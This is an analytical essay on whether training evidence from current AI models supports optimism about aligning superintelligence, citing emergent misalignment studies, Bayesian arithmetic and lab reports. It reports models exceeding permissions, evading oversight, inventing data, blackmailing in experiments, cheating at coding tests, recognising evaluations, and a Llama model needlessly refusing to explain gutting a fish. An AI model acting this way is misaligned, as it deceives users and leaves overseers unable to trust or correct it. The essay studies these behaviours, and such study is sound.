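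A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view, replied that selection doesn't correct traits it doesn't test. A tiger is bright orange because its prey can't easily tell orange from green. Pug breeders got the flat faces they wanted, but also dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders also start from an animal they know well, whereas nobody understands much of what goes on inside a large network. Another participant answered that nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, but AI developers have far more control than breeders because they can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want.

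The comparison with breeding is also misleading because a puppy can't pretend to be gentle until someone takes it home, but an AI that recognised a test might behave well only until the test was over.

Both comparisons imply that training shapes the behaviour it rewards. They disagree about how closely everything else will follow, and researchers can test that.

### What narrow training does to other behaviour

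In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model produced malicious advice and statements that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The effect varied considerably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The apparent motive for writing insecure code also seems to have mattered more than the code itself. *On Emergent Misalignment* (thezvi) reports that the model did not become misaligned if the examples contained secure code, or if the user had asked for insecure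 code for a computer security class.

Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and those researchers found the real ones highly surprising. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted the outcome either, and called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. If training a model in one bad habit makes it behave badly in general, the model may have a single sense of good and bad that affects everything it does, and training it in one good habit might then make it behave better in general.

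Later experiments suggest more mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein gave models the beginnings of sentences to complete, such as what they would do if someone betrayed them. A large model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. But only two of the 12 open models they tested, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. The models had usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned, so in five of seven cases the researchers could prevent the misalignment by stopping training early and still keep at least 90% of the coding skill.

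It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight models and 13 sets of training data. Small details of the data can matter a lot. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in length between the good and bad answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

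In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict which questions a model would answer badly after training on harmful examples. Before the training, they fed the questions to the original model and recorded the pattern of numbers that each one produced inside it. The closer this pattern was to the average for the harmful examples, the worse the model answered that question after training. The average rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that bad behaviour always decreased as distance increased. Rewriting the same examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect.

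This counts against Yudkowsky's hopeful idea of one central sense of good and bad. If the effects of good examples fade as situations become less like the training data, as those of bad examples do, good training will be weakest in the many unfamiliar situations a superintelligence would face.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's training data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 tests that outsiders had designed or OpenAI already used for other purposes. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly worse on three tests.

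In a second experiment, the extra conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a big improvement but still a poor score. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small model, which became safer in categories that the researchers had left out of its training.

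The health result is more likely if training instils a general tendency to behave well than if it instils a jumble of unrelated drives, because advice about medicines has little to do with cheating at programming. Suppose the result had an 80% chance under the first view and a 40% chance under the second. The likelihood ratio is then two, which would raise someone's confidence in the general tendency from 10% to about 18%. A pessimist could argue for a ratio nearer one, since a model that had only learned what graders like would also do better on many different tests.

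Good behaviour may also be easy to undo. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to improve models at the earliest stage of training, but all of them still became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues, however, found that their model held up better than the ordinary one when they later trained it on unsafe medical answers. If good behaviour is fragile, that is more a reason to worry about accidents and sabotage than a reason to think training can't produce it.

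### How often current models misbehave

OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of interactions involving its internal coding agents, according to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. Each common kind of misbehaviour appeared in under 1% of these interactions, and the company saw no scheming or sabotage in real use.

Rates can be much higher in tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. In one OpenAI test, a model is given a difficult or impossible task and scored on whether it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model never exceeds its permissions, because a model with a 1% chance of doing so on each attempt would still get through 100 attempts without a lapse about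 37% of the time.

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six accounts of worrying behaviour. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases Involving Deception* reports that the behaviour included trying to evade oversight, inventing data and uploading files without the user's consent. thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* describes how OpenAI took one misaligned internal model offline until it had built new safeguards. Optimists rely on this kind of correction, but it worked here on a model that people could still switch off.

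Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in similar incidents, such as models choosing blackmail in experiments, cheating at programming or encouraging users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is rare and resembles human misconduct. They may be right that it isn't alien, but a superintelligence with the vices of a human dictator would also be a disaster.

The better argument for optimism is that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it planning to kill anyone. Pessimists say that a superintelligence would hide such plans until it could win. But today's models are not that careful, so if training commonly made them hostile, people should often see signs of it. The misbehaviour that people do find looks more like cutting corners to finish a task. This is modest evidence against training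 usually producing hostile models at the present level of ability. It is weaker evidence against the indifference that Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear.

A low rate of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee a low risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the company called the model both its best-aligned so far and probably its greatest alignment risk. A model that misbehaves a tenth as often as another, but does 50 times as much damage each time, causes five times as much harm on average.

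Good results are also weaker evidence of alignment if the model can recognise a test. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra can recognise evaluations, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that its own tests were of limited use as a result. Suppose an aligned model passes a test 95% of the time, while a misaligned one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 95% of the time if it does. The table shows how confident someone who began at 50% should be that the model is aligned after it passes.

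| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | New probability that the model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 50% | 58% | 1.7 | 62% |
| 90% | 88% | 1.1 | 52% |

### Knowing what is right

Older worries about AI often assumed that it would take instructions too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, it refused, explaining that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. He cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, and by Schramowski and colleagues, as evidence that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding.

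Thorstad also doubts that earlier laboratory failures provide much evidence about such models. In one, an agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests. The agent was very simple, and any current language model can explain why this would be a mistake.

These results are strong evidence that developers don't have to write out human values rule by rule, but much weaker evidence about what an AI will do. Yudkowsky and Soares always expected a superintelligence to understand morality, and under the orthogonality thesis, it could understand morality without caring about it. Both sides should therefore have expected a capable model to give the right answer about the tumours, so the likelihood ratio for that answer is close to one.

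After Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, some of its answers became hostile to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of ChatGPT's behavior contradicting its statements. They report that it will say nobody should encourage a person's psychotic beliefs, and then encourage them.

### From present models to superintelligence

The main objection to this evidence is that it comes from AI too weak to take over. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call emergent misalignment a positive but minor update and say that weak AI may be more useful than they expected. They doubt that a model's concept of goodness matches the real thing. An early version of Meta's Llama refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. A superintelligence that pursued a slightly wrong concept of goodness as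 far as possible could do much more harm.

They also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. A little training makes the same model express good or bad values, so they want to know what drives the underlying system that selects which role it plays. Engineers would have to get this right on the first try, while the AI was still weak.

Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between helpless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. If AI passes through a similar stage, people can find problems and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* adds that an AI of roughly human ability might attack too soon and lose, especially if it feared that retraining would change its goals. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares haven't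 shown that the break between safe and deadly AI will be as sharp as they claim, though he allows that ability might jump at some threshold, as it seems to have done between chimpanzees and humans.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes aligning increasingly capable AIs in small steps instead of one great leap. Developers would first build an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that take an expert a year. They would then ask it to build one they could trust with two-year projects, and so on. Each AI would only have to align a slightly better successor, and the work going into oversight would grow as the systems became more capable.

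A commenter objected that this assumes a solution at the first step. AI still cheats on one-hour programming tasks, and alignment research is much harder to check than those are. The commenter recalled an experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because the human graders couldn't tell the difference. An AI might similarly learn to produce convincing but unsound safety research.

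Small failures could also build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its good behaviour, that behaviour has about a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of surviving 20 handovers. At 99%, the chance is about 82%. The essay is more optimistic, because each AI may correct inherited faults as well as copy them. It would have to recognise those faults and want to correct them.

### Whether evidence can separate the two views

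Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares let no result count against their view and explain each new finding only after it appears. This is close to claiming that only a catastrophe could get the two sides to agree. The complaint goes too far, since Yudkowsky admitted that emergent misalignment surprised him and became more hopeful about what people could do with AI before it turned dangerous, but he said the result didn't change how he expects things to end.

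A simple model shows how both can be true. Let $g$ be the chance that developers can make AI of roughly present ability behave well, and let $c$ be the chance that whatever holds for such AI also holds for a superintelligence. If it doesn't carry over, let the chance of a good outcome be $b$. Then:

$$P(\text{good outcome}) = c\,g + (1-c)\,b$$

Suppose that $b$ is 5%, and that two people agree that experiments raise $g$ from 50% to 90%. If one puts $c$ at 90%, their estimate of a good outcome should rise from about 46% to 82%. If the other puts $c$ at 5%, theirs should rise only from about 7% to 9%.

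Successive generations of AI provide some evidence about $c$ before anyone builds a superintelligence. If good behaviour carries over, methods that work on one generation should mostly work on the next. Pessimists expect them to fail as models become more capable. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less aligned than the company's more capable recent models, which doesn't fit the simple view that alignment worsens with capability. But in September 2026, Anthropic reported that its later Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than an Opus model in the same audit.

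The trend in oversight is less encouraging. Anthropic says that it still struggles to find the most concerning behaviour in tests before release, and that monitoring models and stopping them from cheating to earn rewards in training get harder as the models advance. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though it did much better at staying within its permissions. Pessimists predicted this loss of visibility more confidently than optimists did, so it should lower estimates of $c$ somewhat. It also makes future good test results harder to trust.
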